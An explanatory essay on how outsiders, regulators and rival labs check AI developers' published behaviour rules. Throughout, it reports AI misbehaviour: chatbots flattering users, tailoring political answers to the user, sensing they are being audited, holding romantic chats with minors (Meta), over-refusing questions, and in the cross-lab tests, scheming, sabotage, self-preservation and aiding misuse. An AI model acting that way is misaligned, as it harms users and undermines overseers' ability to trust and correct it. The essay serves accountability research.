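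OpenAI's Model Spec includes a worked example in which a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide one, and a response that dwells on the need for ethical justification counts as a violation. An anti-smoking campaigner might well dislike the result, but their complaint would be about the rule itself, since neither the model nor OpenAI has broken it.

Publishing a rule lets people make that complaint before the rule does much harm. In the 2024 draft, OpenAI told its models not to try to change anyone's mind. If a user insisted that the Earth was flat, the recommended reply was "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" OpenAI said it especially wanted feedback on this principle. Later editions had a section called "Seek the truth together".

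Outsiders can't scrutinize rules that a company keeps to itself. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, removed the passages and said they were inconsistent with its policies. It would have been a poor defence to say that a chatbot behaving this way was following the document, because most people would think worse of a company that had approved such conversations in writing than of one whose chatbot had malfunctioned. People can use a company's own rules to show that it broke its word, but they have to judge whether its conduct was acceptable by the law or public expectations.

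### When a company deletes a commitment first

In 2018 Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted the list in February 2025, and could then take on such work without breaking any of its own published rules. The list covered uses of Google's technology, not how a chatbot would answer, but a developer could delete a line from a behaviour specification in the same way.

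If only the current text counts, a company can avoid breaking a rule by deleting it before doing what it forbids. Critics can respond by judging the deletion itself. That seems reasonable, although companies sometimes delete rules for good reasons, and punishing every deletion would discourage them from writing rules down.

American privacy law offers a partial model. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it to marketers and later changed its privacy policy to permit this. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one, and Gateway Learning settled.

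This reasoning is hard to apply to chatbots. Personal data remains tied to the promise under which a company collected it, whereas each new conversation takes place under whatever specification is in force that day. A business that signed a long contract because of a particular commitment might have a legal claim if the developer dropped that commitment. An ordinary user who noticed the change could usually only stop using the chatbot.

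### Do published rules make promises enforceable?

The Gateway Learning case is part of a longer history that gives supporters of self-written rules their best argument. In the 1990s most American companies had no general legal duty to publish a privacy policy. Many published one anyway, and the FTC began to treat broken privacy promises as deception. Under its long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A behaviour specification could work the same way. If OpenAI secretly trained ChatGPT to keep people talking for the sake of revenue, a regulator could point to its published commitment as a false statement.

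A single bad answer from a model would be a weak basis for a regulator's case, because OpenAI openly says that its models fall short of the Spec. A false statement about the company's intentions would be a stronger basis, but proving one would probably take internal documents or a witness. Vague promises would be the weakest basis, since American courts tend to dismiss general boasts as "puffery" that no reasonable consumer relies on.

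The main objection is that this kind of enforcement rewards companies for promising little. Suppose two developers' chatbots flatter users equally, but only one developer has published a rule against flattery. Only that developer has made a promise that a regulator can call deceptive, though the harm is the same. Its lawyers might reasonably advise it to delete the rule or replace it with a vaguer sentence about caring for users.

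Supporters can reply that promises also bring in business. Fortune notes that Anthropic has worked hard to present Claude as the safer choice for corporate customers, based partly on its constitutional approach. A company that makes no such promises gives up that advantage. This reply is fairly convincing for corporate customers, who can compare documents and negotiate contracts, but weaker for someone who downloads a free chatbot and never learns that a specification exists.

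Legislators can reduce the advantage of publishing no rules by requiring companies to publish rules and follow them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, does this for catastrophic risks. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A similar law covering how developers handle the values they build into AI would stop companies from avoiding scrutiny by publishing nothing. But unless the law also set some minimum content, a company could comply by publishing a specification too vague to violate.

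## Who checks how AI systems behave, and what can they see?

Rules for AI developers have little effect if nobody can tell when a company breaks them. In Valencia, a farmer waiting for water could see whether his neighbour had closed the irrigation gate. Checking on a chatbot is harder, because it talks to each user separately and the developer keeps most of the evidence. Outsiders can question the chatbot themselves, read what the developer publishes, or get documents and testimony from people who work there.

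### Journalists and Meta's chatbot rules

By the summer of 2025, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Meta's chatbots flirted and engaged in sexual role-play with teenagers, and Fast Company had reported that some of the company's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. These reports left open the possibility that the chatbots were malfunctioning, but in August Reuters obtained the rules that Meta had written for them.

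Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carried the Reuters report on Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out which behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist.

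Meta's standards allowed romantic exchanges with children, including a reply effusively praising the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but allowed a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A chatbot could also write a false article saying that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the claim was untrue. If a user asked for a picture of Taylor Swift topless, covering her breasts with her hands, the system could instead show her holding an enormous fish.

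Meta removed the passages about romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not check the correction.

Politicians reacted within days. On 15 August the Republican senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, announced an investigation by the Senate subcommittee he chaired. He gave Meta until 19 September to hand over every draft and version of the standards, its records of incidents involving minors, and documents showing who had decided to change the rules and why. The Democratic senator Ed Markey repeated an earlier request that Meta keep minors off its chatbots. PPC Land reported that the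 Brazilian authorities gave Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. It also reported that the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, had misled children by presenting their chatbots as mental health services.

A leaked Meta document prompted 44 attorneys general to write to Meta and other AI companies on 25 August. MLex's *More than 40 US state AGs demand companies end predatory AI interactions* (2025) counted 42 states and two territories among the signatories. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) listed 13 recipients, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. 404 Media reported that the letter warned companies they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

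At the end of August Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a new version. By then Meta also faced lawsuits over child safety, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to Reuters' reporting.

The leak showed that Meta had approved the behaviour, which testing could not have proved. It did not show how often chatbots behaved this way, or whether other companies had similar rules. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found it frustrating that such documents are confidential, since they are among the best descriptions of how these systems can be expected to behave. Journalists see them only when someone inside a company takes the risk of leaking them.

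### How an academic audit works

Academic researchers rarely see internal documents, but they can put the same questions to many systems and count the answers. Rival developers also test one another's models. An audit of a system's values usually has four steps:

1. The researchers write prompts that raise the issue, such as questions about abortion or requests for praise.
2. They send each prompt to each system, often many times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions.
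3. People or other AI models judge the answers, for instance by scoring them from "left" to "right" or by marking whether they comply with a rule.
4. The researchers compare the scores with a standard, which might be political neutrality, expert advice or the developer's own specification.

The second step limits what an audit can find. If a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a certain question 2 per cent of the time, researchers who ask it 50 times have a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If the rate is one in a thousand, their chance falls to 5 per cent, and they would need to ask about 3,000 times to raise it to 95 per cent. At that rate, a chatbot that answers the question a million times a day would give about a thousand unacceptable answers daily.

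The fourth step is the most open to dispute, because people who disagree about the standard will disagree about the result.

### Asking the public about political slant

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall used the public's perceptions as their standard for political slant. As Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Just over 10,000 Americans then compared the answers in pairs and judged their slant, making about 180,000 assessments.

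On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans perceived a slant in all eight companies' models, and Democrats perceived one in seven companies' models. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI's models, at four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and trusted them more, so developers could apparently reduce the perceived slant with a simple instruction.

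Republicans and Democrats agreed, so the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But Hall acknowledges that how slanted an answer seems doesn't show whether it is correct. The researchers chose questions that depend mostly on values, such as whether to keep the death penalty, and their method would be much less suitable for a factual question like whether vaccines cause autism. Hall also says that surveys this large are too expensive to run regularly.

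### Holding developers to their own specifications

*SpecEval* judges each developer against its own published rules, which avoids the argument over neutrality. The researchers took 118 statements from documents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each one, a model invented situations to test the statement, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turned them into prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all, and checked a small sample by hand. They gave the prompts to 16 models and had other models judge whether each answer complied.

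The main measure uses each developer's own model as the judge, so a company can hardly blame a poor score on a hostile grader. Anthropic's model complied with its developer's rules 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. A model might be lenient towards answers like its own, but scores averaged over judges from all three companies were similar to these.

Google's low score may be unfair. Its rules came from a 2022 paper on Sparrow, a research chatbot, and Chan points out in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models. The judges also made mistakes that a person probably would not. Under one of OpenAI's rules, models should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic safety advice, and judges marked answers as violations because they explained how to perform CPR, which could save a life. OpenAI's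 wording was partly at fault, and an audit like this can help expose such problems.

In March 2026 OpenAI published its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts covering every section of the Model Spec that deals with text. An AI grader with access to the Spec and a short marking guide scores each answer five times, and OpenAI uses the median. GPT-4o complied on 72 per cent of prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent, and two later models on 84 and 87 per cent. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test doesn't weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts also describe everyday situations and leave out attempts to trick the model. Outsiders can still use the test to check, prompt by prompt, how OpenAI interprets its own rules.

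### Does a chatbot treat all its users alike?

The audits above mostly test how a system answers a typical user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) tested whether six systems treated users differently depending on their politics. Timoneda publicly committed to his design before collecting data, then ran 7,500 scripted conversations, 50 for each combination of system, topic and type of user. In most conversations, an imaginary user revealed a political view over several messages, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer.

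Two AI judges from different companies scored the answers on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), with 4 to 6 counting as neutral. They agreed on 94 per cent of classifications. A human coder checked 700 classifications and agreed with the judges reasonably well, though less closely than the judges agreed with each other.

On abortion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in more than 90 per cent of its answers, and those answers shifted towards the user's politics, averaging 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma declined to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Anthropic's Claude took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they aim to treat political views evenly, but neither fully did so here.

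Timoneda also asked the systems whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six adapted their answers to the user's taste, which suggests that their restraint on politics comes from how developers built them rather than from an inability to tell what users want to hear.

Average scores can hide this kind of unequal treatment. If a chatbot gives liberals answers that score 10 and conservatives answers that score 0, its average is 5, the same as a chatbot that gives everyone a balanced answer. Timoneda compared two releases of xAI's Grok and found that its treatment of users had changed while its average position stayed about the same.

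Audits that do not give the user an identity have a related problem. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only what the questioner said about themselves. On 500 questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 per cent of the time. The figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent when the questioner claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

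When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94 per cent of the answers mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic, so the models seem to have inferred who was testing them. The models also predicted that this person would want the Democratic answer about three-quarters of the time. The leftward lean could still be real, since people who reveal nothing about themselves may well get the same answers. But a single score is weak evidence of how the models will answer a conservative user.

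### Ratings of companies

Rating organisations examine companies instead of an AI system's individual answers, relying mainly on what the companies publish and are willing to say when asked.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness, most of them about training data, computing power, testing and the use of models after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall probably reflects stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent a year earlier.

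The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then gave grades, which the institute averaged.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
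| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Only two of the 37 indicators deal directly with the rules developers write for their models. One covers whether a company discloses its system prompts, and the other covers whether it publishes a behaviour specification. A few others use benchmarks of harmful or untrustworthy output. No indicator is devoted to political slant or flattery. Most of the rest concern catastrophic risks, security and corporate governance, so a company could greatly improve its grade without changing how its chatbot responds to a lonely teenager or a question about immigration.

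The index is better at catching companies that go back on commitments. Its reviewers noticed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems became too dangerous. Because the reviewers ask much the same questions every six months, they can spot a deleted commitment that an ordinary user would miss. They have less success with companies that ignore them, such as Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not return the institute's survey.

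### Incident databases and users' screenshots

The AI Incident Database, open to the public since 2020, collects reports of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Editors group reports of the same event and record which companies allegedly built and deployed the system. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor that uses software to scan the news.

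These databases are the closest thing to a shared record of AI developers' past offences. A regulator or an app store could look up a company's earlier incidents in one place, though neither is required to. The entries depend heavily on press coverage, so they over-represent famous companies and shocking events. If the number of entries doubles in a year, AI systems may be behaving worse, more people may be using them, or more reporters may be covering the subject. Chan adds that it can be hard to tell whether an incident is an isolated failure or a symptom of a wider problem, and this is true even of two hundred reports if the chatbot has a billion users.

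Many incidents come to light when users post their conversations. In April 2025, ChatGPT users posted many examples of flattery from an updated GPT-4o on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update after these complaints. When hundreds of millions of people use a product, they will quickly notice a change that affects most conversations.

They are much worse at noticing subtler problems. A user whom a chatbot has manipulated may never realise it, as Chan points out. Someone who gets a refusal can't know that a person with different politics got an answer. Screenshots can also mislead by leaving out earlier messages or personal settings that told the chatbot how to behave. And the most harmful conversations may stay private until after the harm is done. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before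 they died by suicide. In some of these cases, relatives found the conversations only after the death.

### Employees who speak out

Unlike outsiders, employees can see the instructions to trainers, the test results that managers overruled, and the reasons for a change, but the law protects them unevenly.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff who assess or manage safety risks at large AI developers when they report violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the authorities or certain people inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A chatbot that flirts with children or slants its political answers would not meet that definition.

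An employee who reports such behaviour has to rely on more general laws. California protects workers who tell a government agency or a supervisor about conduct they reasonably believe is illegal. That could cover reports that a company secretly broke a published promise to its users, but it would help an employee less if the company had made no such promise. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but many of developers' choices about values do not breach the Act. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would protect people in AI companies who report substantial dangers to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal.

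Whistleblower laws also tend to favour reports to regulators over leaks to the press. EU law protects public disclosures only in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Someone who leaks a rulebook like Meta's to a reporter may therefore take a considerable legal risk, even if the leak does a lot of good.

Contracts can further discourage people from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news website Vox reported it. Three of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators cover whistleblowing. The institute found Meta's written policy reasonable but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

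### Why tests miss what users see

Most academic audits reach a model through its application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers. This is quick and cheap, but it bypasses the app that most people use, along with the system prompt and filters that the company adds there. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), for example, used an API with no system prompt to test how 17 chatbots respond to users who have suicidal thoughts and turn down a suggestion to seek help. Someone in the same situation could get a better or worse answer in the ChatGPT app.

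*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) collected answers from the chatbots' public interfaces and found that API results do not reliably predict them. Testing the interface is slow, however. To avoid burdening the companies, the researchers limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours, or 1,200 a day. At that rate, Timoneda's script of more than 12,000 messages per system would take over ten days for each one.

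An AI product can change significantly in ten days. The researchers who studied suicidal thoughts tested models in September 2026, and companies released six of those models while the study was under way. A developer can also rewrite a system prompt overnight without telling anyone. Even when a company publishes its prompt, as xAI does, outsiders cannot confirm that it is the one in use. Chan suggests that special hardware could one day certify this, though it would somewhat reduce performance.

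Developers could fill many of these gaps, because only they can examine large numbers of real conversations. Chan proposes that they regularly report how well their released models follow each part of their specifications, including every significant violation and what they did about it. Outsiders would still have to trust much of what developers report, although assessors some companies have recently let inside may be able to check part of it.

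### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Researchers can also be penalized for testing AI systems. Many companies' terms of service restrict automated queries or attempts to get around safeguards, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* warns that others who use its methods may face legal or practical barriers. A company can suspend the account of a researcher who makes its chatbot misbehave, because the researcher looks much like someone who means harm. Even if companies seldom do this, the possibility may deter people who don't have a university's lawyers to defend them.

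In March 2024 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI systems. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow agreed rules, such as protecting users' privacy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least offer an independent appeal. Hundreds of researchers, journalists and lawyers signed an open letter in support. To address the risk that people who want to misuse a system will call themselves researchers, Longpre and colleagues said that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, and that the promise would cover only those who followed the rules.

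A second proposal, made in 2025 by an overlapping group, covers what happens after someone finds a problem. Software companies have long used coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a security flaw privately and the company gets time to fix it before the public is told. The group wanted AI developers to handle reports of every kind of flaw this way, using a standard form. Because a prompt that gets past the safeguards on one company's model often works on others, a central body would send each report to every developer whose models might have the flaw.

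Developers have adopted these ideas mainly for security and catastrophic risks. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all run bug bounties, in which they pay people who report certain flaws and usually promise not to sue those who follow the rules. The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with extending its bounties to catastrophic risks. But when OpenAI launched its bounty programme in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' outputs. A researcher who finds that a company's chatbot flatters vulnerable people usually has to publish the result and hope that the company responds, without the legal protection and payment often offered for finding a way into its servers.

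## Do rival AI companies police one another?

AI developers are better placed than most outsiders to find faults in a competitor's chatbot. They employ professional testers and already run competitors' models regularly to compare them with their own. Ostrom's irrigators also watched one another in the course of their ordinary work. But developers, like other outsiders, see only the chatbot's answers and whatever the competitor chooses to publish.

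Developers also have less reason than farmers to object to a neighbour's offence. A farmer can't replace the water that a neighbour takes, but a developer that loses customers to a flattering chatbot can win them back by making its own chatbot flatter them too. If the flattery becomes a scandal, competitors may gain some of the offender's users. Competitors lose most clearly when the public or legislators blame the whole industry for what one company did.

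### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. They published the results together on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the tests could run.

OpenAI tested whether the Claude models obeyed higher-ranking instructions when a user tried to override them, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safeguards), made up facts, or schemed against the people supervising them. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude kept to its instructions very well but resisted jailbreaks less well than its own o3 and o4-mini models. Claude refused to answer up to 70 per cent of difficult factual questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more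 facts.

Anthropic's tests came closer to measuring the values that models act on. They covered flattery, help with harmful requests, sabotage and self-preservation. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. But o3 behaved better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in most respects, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report. Every model except o3 flattered the simulated users to some degree.

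Both companies published results that favoured the other, which makes the reports more believable. The comparisons are still rough. For one test, OpenAI reused conversations that its staff had developed to attack particular models, so they may have been less effective against Claude. Anthropic used Claude models for much of its scoring. Both companies also tested the models in deliberately difficult situations, so the results don't show how often ordinary users would see the same behaviour.

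In its report, OpenAI called on AI companies to "hold each other accountable", but neither company attached any consequence to a bad result. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and could say it had already reduced the flattery.

The exercise also depended on each company's consent. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic team up for joint AI safety study*, noted that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged misuse. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but it could have refused, whereas a Valencian farmer could not stop his neighbour from looking at his gate.

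### When one company grades the others

In November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of Claude with competitors' models that did not require the competitors' cooperation. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair asked for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether a model had given both sides equally thorough and helpful answers.

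| Model | Developer | Even-handedness | Ran with its developer's system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic did not rank its own model first, but some of its choices could have helped Claude. It had recently added instructions about political balance to Claude's system prompt, and it tested Claude with that prompt but GPT-5 without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the lack of a prompt, although Gemini had no prompt either and came first.

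The ranking also depended on the measure. Anthropic treated even-handedness as the main result, but it also measured how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 led on acknowledging opposing views, and Grok did best on refusals. Anthropic looked at only one reply to each prompt, so it could not have detected a chatbot that adapts to a user's politics over a longer conversation, as Timoneda found some do.

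Anthropic checked its grader by having GPT-5 judge some of the same answers. The two agreed about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, they differed most over Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite answer that did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4 had the worst score in the table, and that score therefore depends more than any other on which model graded it.

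Anthropic had its own reasons to publish the comparison. According to Fortune (2025), it came when the Trump administration's new purchasing rules had made accusations of political bias a business risk and Anthropic was under particular pressure. A company defending itself can still produce useful evidence, and Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so that competitors could rerun the test and dispute the result. OpenAI had published a test of political bias a month earlier, but it covered only OpenAI's models.

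Anthropic has also made it easier for others to run tests. In October 2025 it released Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source auditing tool. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, and an AI "auditor" plays the user and simulates any tools the model being tested tries to use. A second AI model, the judge, scores the conversation for problems such as flattery and deception, and picks out the worst examples for a person to read. Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models from several companies, and its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowly scored best. Anyone who doubts that ranking can download Petri and use a different model as the judge.

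In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Anthropic and another developer, Thinking Machines Lab, tested OpenAI's models against OpenAI's own rules. They generated over 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

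Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. In a random sample, judges flagged all five models' answers to only 1.1 per cent of requests. The figure rose to 5.1 per cent for requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly with one another. Many of these failures came from the Spec itself, which required the models both to assume that users mean well and to avoid helping with harm. A competitor's researchers had thus identified places where OpenAI's rules needed work.

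Three AI judges assessed the OpenAI answers and often disagreed. Anthropic's Claude flagged 48 per cent of them, Google's Gemini 37 per cent and OpenAI's o3 36 per cent. Gemini also came from a competitor but was about as lenient as o3, so bias against a rival does not explain Claude's strictness very well. The larger unfairness is that only OpenAI faced this check, because it was then the only developer with a detailed public specification.

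### Public criticism and advertising

Employees sometimes criticise a competitor directly. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it did not publish a system card, the document in which developers usually report a new model's safety tests. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", though he said he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the omission reckless but conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems too. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it was not a frontier model.

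xAI published a card for Grok 4 about six weeks after the launch. The criticism may have helped, but journalists and independent researchers were complaining as well. Barak and Marks were also speaking for themselves, and their employers imposed no penalty.

AI companies can be careless when they criticize one another in advertising. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials in which a chatbot interrupted its personal advice to promote a product. OpenAI had recently announced advertisements in ChatGPT, but said it would label them and keep them separate from the answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the commercials dishonest. They raised a real question about whose interests a chatbot serves, but gave viewers a poor idea of what OpenAI planned to do. An American company can sue a competitor over false advertising that costs it business, but that right doesn't cover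 a chatbot's slanted or flattering answers.

Even sincere warnings about competitors can serve a company's interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have called for more scrutiny of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, feared that the resulting rules would entrench the largest companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells a competing product, argues that developers cannot withdraw open-weight models or repair their safeguards after release, and he may well be right.

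### Why competitors can't easily punish together

A developer can criticise a competitor or stop buying its services, but if several developers agree to cut it off, they risk breaking antitrust law. In an unusually close parallel, the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers in 1941. The guild's members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their work, hoping to stop manufacturers from making them. The guild sent people into shops to look for copies, ran tribunals to hear disputes, and fined members who broke its rules. It had many of the features that Ostrom later admired.

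The Court has since been more lenient with associations that expel a member, unless the association has market power or controls something businesses need to compete. So expulsion is legally safest when the expelled company loses little besides its membership.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence under antitrust law either. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, discusses a 1978 case in which an engineers' association argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead also points out that the features that would make an agreement to pause AI development work, such as verification and consequences for companies that defect, would also prove an illegal agreement.

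An agreement between AI developers to test one another's chatbots for flattery carries much less antitrust risk than an agreement to stop releasing products. The risk grows if the developers also agree to withhold a product or penalise whoever does badly. Uncertainty about the rules may discourage even the safer kinds of cooperation. *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* notes that the US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on possible new guidelines in February 2026, without publishing a draft.

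In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman had replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been in contact for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to be wary of much smaller agreements.

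Few people outside the companies want to give them an antitrust exemption. Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One expert said industries have long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission has also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

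### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how the Forum supports a fund for safety research and runs a voluntary arrangement for sharing information, about which very little is public. The Forum concentrates on severe risks, such as AI help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and political slant and flattery fall outside its main work.

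The Forum does not appear to have published any procedure for fining, suspending or expelling a member. It also had no authority over xAI, which was not one of its six members.

Forum members have cooperated more readily against companies that take something from them. Robo Rhythms' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Just United Against Chinese AI Theft* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to share intelligence about Chinese developers that copy their models by collecting large numbers of answers. Anthropic alone had counted 16 million unauthorised exchanges. In this case the developers resemble irrigators, because each loses directly when someone else breaks the rule, whereas they lose much less when a competitor's chatbot gives a lonely user bad advice.

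### How nuclear operators discipline one another

American nuclear power companies go much further in policing one another. In March 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by the end of the year the companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a US nuclear plant belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants visits each plant, watches people work, and grades the plant's performance. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so a badly run plant embarrasses its owner in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer can also charge that owner more.

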